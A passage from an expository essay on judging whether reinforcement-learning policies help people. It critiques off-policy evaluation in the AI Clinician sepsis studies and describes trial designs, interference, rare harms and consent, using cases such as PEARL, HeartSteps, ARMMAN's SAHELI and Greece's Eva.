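The number of matching records falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. In the coin-toss example, 5 steps would leave 625 matching records out of 20,000, and 20 steps would probably leave none. Gottesman and colleagues' test set had 3,855 sepsis patients, but on average only 25 had any weight under the RL policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate mostly described people with short stays. Even a policy that always chose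 the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Rhee's stroke study had only two decision points per patient, yet its effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894.

A *high-confidence lower bound* is a cautious estimate. If 16 of 20 matching patients survived, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and a rough 95% lower bound is 80 − 1.65 × 9, or about 65%. If all 20,000 patients had received the new policy and 80% had survived, the bound would be 79.5%. A developer can require the lower bound to exceed the result under current practice before going further. The Seldonian safety test uses the same idea.

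The bound allows for bad luck in the sample, but it is valid only under several assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.
- The old decision-makers sometimes took each action the new policy would take, in the same situations.
- The developer knows the old probabilities or can estimate them well.

Like the Seldonian test, the bound holds only if future patients resemble those in the records, and it must account for how many policies the developer tried.

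An advertising company that randomised its past choices may know exactly how likely each choice was, but a hospital has to estimate those probabilities from what its doctors did. The recorded action may also be misleading, because a record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether the patient received it, as Zhao points out.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of these methods in medicine is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

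The team trained the system on records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one US teaching hospital, holding back a fifth for validation, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. They used up to 72 hours of each patient's record, split into four-hour steps, and sorted patients into 750 groups by 48 measurements. At each step, the system chose one of five doses of fluid and one of five doses of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

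On the second set of hospitals, weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have used vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

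The AI policy's value seems too high when these values are converted into death rates. For a typical record of 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%, or 8% if very short records dominate the estimate. Either would be an extraordinary improvement for a disease in which, as Komorowski and colleagues noted, the search for new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

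The lower bound left it uncertain whether the AI's policy was better than the doctors'. The team trained 500 versions and selected the one with the highest lower bound. Selecting this way tends to favor versions that were overestimated by chance. Testing the selected version at other hospitals was a good safeguard against this. But when the team recalculated the result with 500 different estimates of the doctors' policy, the AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound only 66.4% of the time.

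The team also had to stop most weights from falling to zero, so they assumed that the system would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and choose another action 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, each action that differs from the recommendation makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Almost every record then has some weight, but a few can still dominate the estimate.

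### Why never treating patients scored well

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that, strangely, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions in the original paper. They argued that the evaluation gave little weight to difficult patients, because a death might not count against the AI if it had recommended something different from what the doctors had done.

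Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients, because the method discards everyone who received a drug. They said this did not discredit the AI policy, which recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This fairly answers the charge that the AI simply favoured doing nothing, but it does not show that the patients who counted most towards the AI's score were typical. Their explanation also confirms that the method can give a high score to a terrible policy. Before the AI Clinician appeared, three members of the team had co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which reported the same odd result for a policy of never treating.

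An invented example separates two problems that can produce this result. Here the treatment lowers the death rate in both groups.

| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

If the records include severity, reweighting correctly estimates that 22.5% of patients would die if everyone received treatment and 30% if nobody did. If the doctors could see who was severely ill but the records don't show it, treatment appears to raise the death rate from 14% to 36.5%. This error is called *confounding*. It occurs because an unrecorded cause influenced both the action and the outcome, and more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

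The second problem is a lack of data on rare actions, and recording severity doesn't solve it. Suppose doctors had left only two severely ill patients untreated and both had survived. The estimated death rate without treatment would be zero. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes this danger for sepsis. The usual treatments for very sick patients have consistently poor outcomes, while rare treatments may have good but unreliable estimated outcomes. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best estimate will therefore tend to choose a rare one. Gottesman and colleagues saw their system recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

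Komorowski and colleagues had guarded against this by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In their reply, they added that in 513 of the 750 patient groups, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237 groups, doctors chose it 5% of the time or less. If doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only 1 record in 8,000 would match the recommendations for three steps in a row.

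The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI's advice is also weak evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same comparison for their own RL policy, a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment. In all three cases, mortality was lowest when the actual dose was close to the recommended one. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to match the doses doctors gave to the patients who survived.

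### Sensitivity to the reward and other choices

Jeter and colleagues also objected to a reward based only on survival. They rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients and found a case where it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. They wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as adequate blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example came from one patient and a different model, and that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival. Both sides have a point, since survival is the outcome that matters but is known too late to show which dose helped.

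*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* showed that changing the reward, the length of a time step, the patient measurements or even the random starting point could substantially change the sepsis policy that a standard algorithm learned. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, each time from a different random starting point. The treatments recommended in the later runs agreed with those in the first only 26% of the time. A high score for one version of a policy is little reason to trust it if a different random starting point can change most of its recommendations.

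Rhee's study shows how a reward can introduce confounding. The policy chose blood-thinning treatment for stroke patients, and the reward was based mainly on their disability three months later. Disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, so with an imperfect model, differences in severity can look like effects of treatment. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted disability.

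| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability and death | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, less the predicted level | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, each less the predicted level | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

The second result had also passed a common check for confounding called the *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. The E-value was about 18, which is very high, but it only covers unrecorded factors, and the problem was a recorded factor that had become part of the reward.

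The correction may also remove some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it removes about a quarter of any true treatment effect, which is too little to explain the whole fall. The remaining gain could be small or zero.

### The 2025 study of vasopressin timing

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL system with a narrower task than the AI Clinician's. Patients with septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first to raise their blood pressure. Each hour, the system decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. The team trained it on records from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on records from 628 other patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

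At the outside hospitals, the system would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The system would typically have started it when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose care resembled the system's recommendations (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients whose care differed from the recommendations died, this odds ratio would mean that about 35% of patients whose care resembled them died.

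This evidence is stronger than the AI Clinician's. With only two actions to choose between, there is more data on each, and the association with lower mortality appeared in every outside dataset. The team also checked for confounding by testing for effects that should not exist, such as whether the rule appeared to influence deaths in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time periods.

However, the records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. For a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, the E-value is only about 1.5, so a moderately strong unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference. The separate result on mortality is still more informative than the estimated reward, which combined survival with blood pressure, organ failure, lactate (a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock) and the norepinephrine dose. Adding vasopressin lets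 doctors use less norepinephrine, so if the reward favoured lower doses, the policy could receive a higher reward without reducing mortality.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a combined relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, and urges caution because the RL study found a larger benefit than expected. A fall from 40% to 35% is a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The trials don't contradict the RL result, especially since timing might matter, but they give little independent support for a benefit that large. In CHEST Physician's article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said the RL study "does not tell us that reinforcement learning is better" than clinicians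 at these decisions.

There appears to be no published randomised trial of either system's advice. Researchers have built a tool that lets clinicians explore the AI Clinician's recommendations. However, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that reliable benchmarks for the AI Clinician and its successors "remain elusive" because they all depend on off-policy evaluation. The vasopressin team plans to use its model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

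The randomised trial VASSPR may answer part of the question. Under its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, some hospitals start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine, and others wait until 0.4. These thresholds lie on either side of the typical doses in the RL study. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026. Better results with the lower threshold would support earlier vasopressin, but a simple threshold might then work as well as the RL rule.

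### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy on a ladder of six rungs.

| Rung | Question | What it can establish | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem clinically sound? | Clinicians and patients can defend the chosen actions and reward | That any policy improves care |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Similar patients received different treatments | That no unrecorded factor influenced those choices |
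| Estimation | Does the policy seem better? | The expected gain and its margin of error, if the assumptions hold | That doctors will use the advice well or that patients will benefit |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The conditions under which the policy remains acceptable | Safety under changes nobody tested |
| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Its effects in the places studied, if the design is sound | The same effects elsewhere or years later |
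| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Whether outcomes or use have changed since release | That the system caused a change, if there is no comparison group |

The AI Clinician reached the third rung and, through its test at other hospitals, part of the fourth. The vasopressin study covered more of the fourth rung by varying the reward, the time steps and the group of patients, but neither has reached the fifth.

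A more rigorous test doesn't make up for skipping a more basic one. If the reward is shorter hospital stays, even a perfect trial could show that a policy shortens stays without revealing that patients leave before they are well enough. Agreement among several estimation methods is also only mildly reassuring, because they may all rely on the same incomplete records. Zhao recommends that researchers report at least two kinds of estimate where possible, along with the effective sample size and the share of decisions for which there is too little data.

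### Simulators and how to check them

Developers can also test a policy in a simulator, which lets them try actions that nobody took in the past and repeat rare emergencies thousands of times. But a simulator built from past records inherits their confounding, and one built from theory depends on the theory being correct. An RL system trained in a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

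Komorowski and colleagues checked the model behind the AI Clinician by simulating 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' usual treatment. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, very close to the actual figure of 22.5%. But a model can reproduce the average result of usual treatment and still be wrong about what happens when a policy gives vasopressors almost twice as often.

A better check tests the simulator on the situations the new policy would create. Developers can set aside the records of patients who happened to receive the treatments the policy recommends, build the simulator without them, and compare the predicted outcomes with the actual ones. Where a randomised trial exists, the simulator should reproduce the difference in outcomes between the trial's groups as well as the average outcome. Developers should also simulate a policy they know is bad, such as never treating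 sepsis. If the simulator rates that policy highly, developers can't rely on it to evaluate policies with subtler flaws. They can also vary the uncertain parts of the simulator, including staffing and demand, and check whether the same policy still performs best.

### Screening policies out

Dropping a candidate policy takes less evidence than releasing one. If a policy depends on actions that doctors almost never took, or does worse than a simple rule under every reasonable estimate, a developer has good reason not to test it in a trial.

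Two studies of online advertising show how this can work. *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compares 19 policies for setting floor prices, the lowest prices at which a site will sell an advertising slot. Shekhar and Howard replayed past auctions with higher floors. If the winning bid was above the new floor, the advertiser paid the old price or the new floor, whichever was higher. Otherwise the slot went unsold. They dropped any policy whose upper bound was below the lower bound of a policy they kept, which left two. The leading policy raised revenue by 47.7% in the replay, with a lower bound of 40.7% after allowing for the number of policies tested. On records from a later season, it raised revenue by 43.9%.

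Even so, *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) recommends a live test rather than a launch. The replay assumes that advertisers would bid exactly as before, but real advertisers might bid less or spend their budgets elsewhere. If their reactions cut revenue 32% below the replayed amount, the whole gain would disappear. Replaying more old auctions could not show how advertisers would react, because they had never faced these floors.

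The main objection to screening is that bad records can also make a good policy look bad. In the invented example above, confounding would lead a developer to reject a treatment that saves lives. Developers should therefore separate policies with evidence against them from policies they cannot assess from the records, as Shekhar and Howard do by keeping a category for unresolved policies. A hospital might investigate an unresolved policy by recording severity better, or by studying a version closer to current practice, which more records would match.

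Screening still makes sense despite these errors because wrongly dropping a policy is less harmful than wrongly releasing one. A developer who drops a policy by mistake loses a possible improvement but can return to it when better data arrive. If a mistaken estimate leads to the release of a harmful policy, patients receive worse treatment.

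## Testing on the people affected

In a live trial, some people get the new policy and others get the comparison policy, or the same people get each at different times. Random assignment tends to average out unrecorded differences between the groups, so confounding is no longer the main worry. A trial also captures reactions to the new policy that old records cannot contain, such as advertisers changing their bids. However, it exposes people to the effects of a policy that nobody has yet shown to work.

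### Randomising people

In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each person to one group for the whole trial. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's PEARL trial, which assigned 13,463 US users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got a daily message encouraging them to be active. The message was chosen at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what stopped them exercising for another, and by RL for the third. The RL system was a bandit that picked one of six themes and whether to send the message in the morning or afternoon. Its reward was the change in the user's steps over the next 24 hours from their usual number.

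| RL group compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 | p-value, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 | 0.01 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 | 0.10 |
| Fixed rule | +238 | +135 | 0.10 |

The comparison with no messages tests whether the whole service gets people to walk more, while the comparison with random messages tests whether RL adds anything. After two months, it is unclear whether RL does, because the 95% interval for the difference between RL and random messages runs from about −15 to +309 steps. The trial would have needed about two and a half times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 147 steps.

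The group without messages was essential for measuring the effect. In the second month, the RL group walked about 490 more steps a day than before the trial, but the group without messages also walked about 290 more. A company that only compared users before and after would have estimated an effect more than twice as large.

Random assignment keeps the groups in a trial comparable only if people stay in it. Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled. The rest withdrew, recorded too few steps or turned out not to qualify. The analysis included 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the RL group, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The abstract presents RL against no messages as a main comparison, but the methods section doesn't include it among the four it lists. The team also registered the trial retrospectively.

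PEARL measured steps, which are only a proxy for health. The trial also reported withdrawals, a possible sign of burden. About 11% of participants formally withdrew, but the rate was highest, at 13.5%, among those who got no messages, so there is little sign that the messages drove people away.

### Randomising moments

A *micro-randomised trial* randomly assigns each participant a treatment many times. Researchers have used this design since 2015 to develop HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks to inactive adults. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions* (2024) describes the first trial, which had only 37 participants. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to interrupt sitting with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. That makes up to 7,770 randomised moments across all participants,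 though according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the app sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was already walking.

Klasnja and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that a suggestion increased the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes by about 14% on average, or 35 steps (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions had a larger effect than suggestions to interrupt sitting.

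This design suits apps because each person serves as their own comparison, so a small trial can show in which situations a message works. But it measures only what happens soon after each message. If a suggestion at noon replaces a walk the person would have taken at two, the trial records a gain even though the day's total is unchanged. If weeks of messages make someone tired of the app, they may walk less whether or not they have just received a suggestion, and comparing those moments won't show the decline.

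A later trial used RL with 91 people who had mildly raised blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) explains that the trial sent suggestions at fixed probabilities for a week before the algorithm began setting the probabilities. The algorithm's reward was the logarithm of steps over the same 30 minutes, and each night it updated its estimate of how well each person responded. According to the protocol for this version, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the algorithm sent fewer suggestions when someone stopped responding, to give them a break.

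The HeartSteps team now doubts the reward. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's feelings about exercise are a better predictor of whether they keep exercising than short bursts of walking are. The next version of HeartSteps will therefore measure those feelings and pair suggestions with something pleasant. If the evidence is right, those feelings are a better proxy for health than short bursts of walking, but they are still a proxy.

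### When one group takes drivers from the other

Both designs assume that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. In a shared market it often does, and this is called *interference*. Suppose a ride-hailing company has 100 free drivers and 120 ride requests in an hour. It randomly assigns half the riders to a new dispatcher that claims drivers slightly faster and wastes slightly less of the drivers' time.

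| Situation | Trips by group A (60 riders) | Trips by group B (60 riders) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old dispatcher | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Trial: only B has the new dispatcher | 45 | 56 | 101 |
| Everyone has the new dispatcher | 51 | 51 | 102 |

In the trial, group B gets 24% more trips than group A, but launching the new dispatcher for everyone would raise trips by only 2%. Most of the measured gain comes from drivers who would otherwise have served group A. As with confounding, collecting more data would not correct the error.

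Interference can also hide a benefit. If the new dispatcher left drivers in places where group A needed them, both groups would gain, and the difference between them would be smaller than the true benefit.

Advertising has the same problem because advertisers use the same budget across auctions. Shekhar and Howard give the example of a site that raises its minimum prices in some auctions. Advertisers may then run out of money sooner and bid less in later auctions, including those that kept the old prices.

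### Randomising time

A *switchback test* avoids this by switching the whole market back and forth between two dispatch policies. DiDi switched every three hours. All riders are under the same policy at any given time, so no group can take drivers from another.

The policies can still affect each other over time. When the old dispatcher takes over, the drivers are where the new one left them. Analysts can reduce this problem by excluding data from the start of each period. In Rawat's account of RL trials in two commercial buildings, control of the cooling alternated daily, and the analysts discarded data from the two hours after each handover.

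Longer periods leave less carry-over but give fewer comparisons. Two weeks contain 112 three-hour periods but only 14 whole days. Even if there are millions of rides, those within a period are not independent observations, because a storm or a football match affects them all. A switchback test also cannot show whether drivers will quit after several months under a policy, since both policies share the same drivers.

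### Comparisons without a full lottery

Sometimes a company cannot randomise its customers at all. When Alibaba tested RL pricing on Tmall, it could not legally charge different customers different prices at the same time. Instead, it compared products priced by RL with similar products priced by staff. This kind of matched comparison over time is called *difference-in-differences*:

estimated effect = (change in the RL group) − (change in the comparison group)

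A holiday that raises sales equally in both groups doesn't affect the comparison. The method depends on the groups changing equally when they are treated the same, and Alibaba checked this. When the same policy set prices for two matched groups, their scores for yearly growth in revenue per visitor were 1.00 and 0.99. In the later test on everyday goods, the best RL version scored 6.07, compared with 1.00 for the staff.

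That check does not rule out interference. Similar products compete, so if RL makes one shampoo more attractive, some of its new buyers would otherwise have bought the matched one. Their switching raises the RL group's sales and lowers the comparison group's, which exaggerates the gain. This exaggeration can be greater when the two products are more alike.

*Synthetic control* is useful when a policy covers only a few hotels or a single city. Analysts build a weighted mix of untreated places, such as 50% of one city, 30% of another and 20% of a third, whose combined outcomes closely matched those of the treated place before the change. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two afterwards. In the Shanghai hotel pilot, researchers drew the five treated hotels at random from ten candidates and built the comparisons from 271 others.

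To judge whether a gap could be chance, analysts can pretend that each untreated place received the policy and see how often an equally large gap appears. DiDi's later launch had one treated city and 36 others, so this test could not give a p-value below 1 in 37. The method also cannot separate the policy's effect from the effect of anything else that happened only in the treated city, such as a new metro line opening.

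These weaknesses suggest that developers should randomise people when outcomes don't spill over between them. If outcomes do spill over but the effects are quick, developers should randomise time periods instead. They should use matched comparisons or synthetic control only when neither is possible.

### What YouTube and Meta measured

YouTube published live tests of its RL recommender in 2019. The main change was a correction that helped the system choose a good set of videos instead of concentrating on the single best one. Compared with the previous version of the model, the correction increased watch time by 0.85% and reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%, so people spent about 1% longer on each video on average.

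Longer viewing does not show that users were better off, and Rawat notes that YouTube reported no explicit measures of safety, quality or diversity. The reward also covered only the next 4 to 10 hours, so neither the training nor the published results would show whether people regretted their viewing a month later.

Meta's tests of its bidding agent, published in 2023, were much larger. The agent competed with the existing bidding formula in two one-week trials, each covering about 50 billion advert impressions. It improved Meta's performance measure by 0.17% in one trial (95% interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and by 0.16% in the other. Revenue also rose. Rawat reports no measure of what happened to the people who saw the adverts.

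Before training the agent, Meta had to explore by adding random variation to the bids on part of its traffic for two weeks, typically changing a bid by about 5%. This reduced performance by about half a percent. If the experiment covered a tenth of traffic, a gain of 0.17% on all traffic would make up for the loss in about four days. But the agent spends advertisers' money, and an advertiser whose week-long campaign fell in the experiment may never benefit from the improved version.

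Some later trials reported more measures. DiDi reported the share of requests that drivers answered, Alibaba's stock-control pilot reported the share of days when products were sold out, and PEARL reported withdrawals from the trial. These figures can reveal poor service, but they provide little information about serious harm or about people outside the service.

### Choosing whom to call in India

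ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages about pregnancy and infant care to new and expectant mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called SAHELI has chosen whom to call. The system went into use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

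SAHELI counts a woman as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It uses details such as her age, education and stage of pregnancy to predict how likely she is to be engaged the following week with and without a call. It then calculates a priority score called the *Whittle index*, which is the smallest reward for *not* calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good. Each week, health workers call the women with the highest scores.

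A woman who is less likely to stop listening can still score higher if a call would help her more. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening from 20% to 60% and another's from 5% to 10%. The first woman gains more from the call, even though the second is more likely to stop listening. The method is called a *restless bandit* because women's engagement changes whether or not anyone calls them, and an ordinary bandit doesn't account for those changes.

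The first trial randomised 23,003 women for seven weeks. The outcome was, roughly, the number of weeks of listening lost since the start.

| Comparison | Reduction in lost weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SAHELI's choice against no calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Calling women in rotation against no calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| SAHELI's choice against rotation | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The last row is the best test of the algorithm, because both groups received calls. It favours SAHELI, but not conclusively.

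A second trial split 9,000 women into three equal groups. One group received no calls, and each of the other two received 300 calls a week for six weeks, scheduled by a different version of SAHELI. The older version was trained to predict engagement accurately, and the newer one to produce call lists that led to more listening. The newer version prevented 560 lost weeks of listening, or 31% of the total in the group without calls, while the older one prevented 181, or 10%. The newer version took about three calls to save each week of listening, and the older one took about ten.

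Listening is still a proxy, so ARMMAN ran a third trial to test whether the calls changed what mothers did. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial divided 34,453 registered women into a group eligible for SAHELI's calls and a group that got only the automated messages. Months later, interviewers who did not know each woman's group asked about her health knowledge and habits. The table gives the results for women who registered in the first two of the trial's three months.

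| Answer after the birth | Without a call | With a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron pills | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium pills | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| "Correct" answer about the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

If the calcium result is right, one extra woman took the pills for every 16 who received a call. However, Dasgupta and colleagues list 22 such comparisons for these women, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls did nothing. Two did, but neither would meet the threshold of about 0.002 that the strictest common correction for 22 comparisons requires. There was no significant difference among women who registered in the third month.

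The comparison also doesn't fully follow the lottery. SAHELI picked 4,495 women in each group, and health workers phoned only those in the first. The researchers then left out 1,026 women who did not answer the call, but could not leave out similar women from the other group because nobody had called that group. Women who answer calls from health workers may already be more likely to take their pills. Matching women by priority score reduces this problem but may not remove it. An earlier study that kept the women who didn't answer found no conclusive effect.

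Dasgupta and colleagues treat the birth-weight result as a sign of knowledge, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. Answers were scored as correct if they were 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more, so a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would apparently have been marked wrong. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect heavier babies, which would be a health outcome, or chance.

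There is good evidence that SAHELI's calls keep women listening, but weaker evidence that they change habits. The third trial did not include a group whose calls were chosen in a simpler way, so it cannot show how much of any benefit came from the algorithm and how much from talking with a health worker.

### Testing travellers in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece used an RL system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*. Travellers filled in a form before arrival, and Eva grouped them by where they came from, their age and their sex. It gave most tests to groups with high recent infection rates and some to groups with little test data. Without those exploratory tests, Eva could have missed a new outbreak in a country that had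 seemed safe.

Greece had no control group, so Bastani and colleagues used the test results to estimate what other policies would have found. Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published case and death figures. The second comparison is more useful, because a government without Eva would probably have used those figures.

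The number of infections found is a closer measure of health than clicks or steps, but the number of illnesses prevented also depends on how quickly the results came back and whether infected travellers stayed away from others.

### Why rare harms escape

Suppose a harm strikes each person independently with probability p. The chance that a trial of n people contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

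(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this rule to groups the size of those above, supposing that nobody in them suffered the harm.

| People | Example | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | First HeartSteps trial | 1 in 12 |
| 91 | HeartSteps with RL | 1 in 30 |
| 1,993 | RL group analysed in PEARL | 1 in 660 |
| 3,000 | One group in ARMMAN's second trial | 1 in 1,000 |
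| 300,000 | None of these | 1 in 100,000 |

Showing that a harm affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000 requires testing about 300,000 people and finding no cases. At that rate, a service with a billion users would still harm 10,000 people.

Many serious harms also happen without the system, which makes them harder to detect. If 1 person in 10,000 would be hospitalised during the trial anyway, the trial needs about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Randomising the same people more often does not make up for having too few people. The 7,770 moments in the first HeartSteps trial came from 37 people, and if none of them had a weak heart, thousands more suggestions would not have revealed a danger to people with weak hearts.

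The largest technology companies could run trials big enough to detect some rare harms, but only if they record those harms. A trial with fifty billion ad impressions can't detect compulsive spending if it measures only advertising performance and revenue.

Researchers can use smaller trials to look for warning signs that are more common than the serious harm itself. For example, a trial of insulin dosing may be too small to detect a difference in comas but large enough to detect one in mildly low blood sugar. This works only if the warning sign and the serious harm have the same causes, so finding no warning signs is weaker evidence than directly showing that the harm is rare.

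### Consent and the cost of exploration

When an RL system explores, it sometimes gives people an option it predicts will be worse for them. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the risks as harming people, burdening them and driving them away. Zhao points out that rapid randomisation can be acceptable for phone messages but unethical for a high-risk treatment.

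Developers can limit the downsides of exploration. The HeartSteps team tests algorithms in a simulator built from earlier trials before giving one to participants. The hotel system chose a random discount about a tenth of the time, but never more than one step away from the discount it estimated to be best. Too little exploration also has downsides. HeartSteps keeps the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, as Gazi and colleagues explain, so some people get a suggestion even when the algorithm estimates that not sending one would be better. Without this rule, the algorithm could stop sending suggestions to someone after a bad week and never detect that suggestions had become useful again.

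Participants in PEARL gave informed consent and could turn the messages off. ARMMAN obtained verbal consent and approval from its own ethics board. Switchback tests deal best with interference, but they make consent much harder to obtain and are the hardest to refuse, because everyone in the city gets the same dispatcher at the same time. A rider who objects can only stop using the app, and a driver who depends on it for a living may not be able to do even that. A company that runs such a test should at least tell people about it, keep the possible losses small and let someone independent review the plan.

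A trial can also disadvantage its comparison group. In ARMMAN's third trial, 4,495 women whom SAHELI would have picked got no call, although earlier trials had shown that calls kept women listening. The usual defence is that health workers could not have called everyone, and that a lottery is a fair way to share out scarce calls. This defence holds as long as the trial does not reduce the total number of calls.

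Supporters of trials reply to ethical objections by pointing out that releasing an untested policy is also an experiment, with more subjects and no comparison group. Suppose a policy seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, and the harm is otherwise very rare. A trial that gives the policy to 10,000 people would harm about 10 of them and would very probably reveal the problem. Releasing it to a million people would harm about 1,000, and without a comparison group the company might blame something else.

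This is a strong argument for testing a policy that the company would otherwise release. It does not justify testing one that nobody has good reason to think beneficial, since the company could keep the existing policy. If the company could ask people before a trial, it is not excused from doing so because a release would have exposed them without asking. If a system keeps exploring after release, consent to a 60-day trial does not cover what it tries on people the following year.

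## Effects that appear slowly or across a market

A well-run trial estimates a policy's effect on the participants during the trial, while the rest of the market stays mostly the same. Full deployment lasts for years and changes the rest of the market too, so its effects can differ from the trial's estimate.

Some effects appear slowly because people take time to adapt. Pandora, a music service, played different numbers of adverts to almost 35 million listeners for 21 months. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Huang, Reiley and Riabov found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a one-month trial would have suggested.

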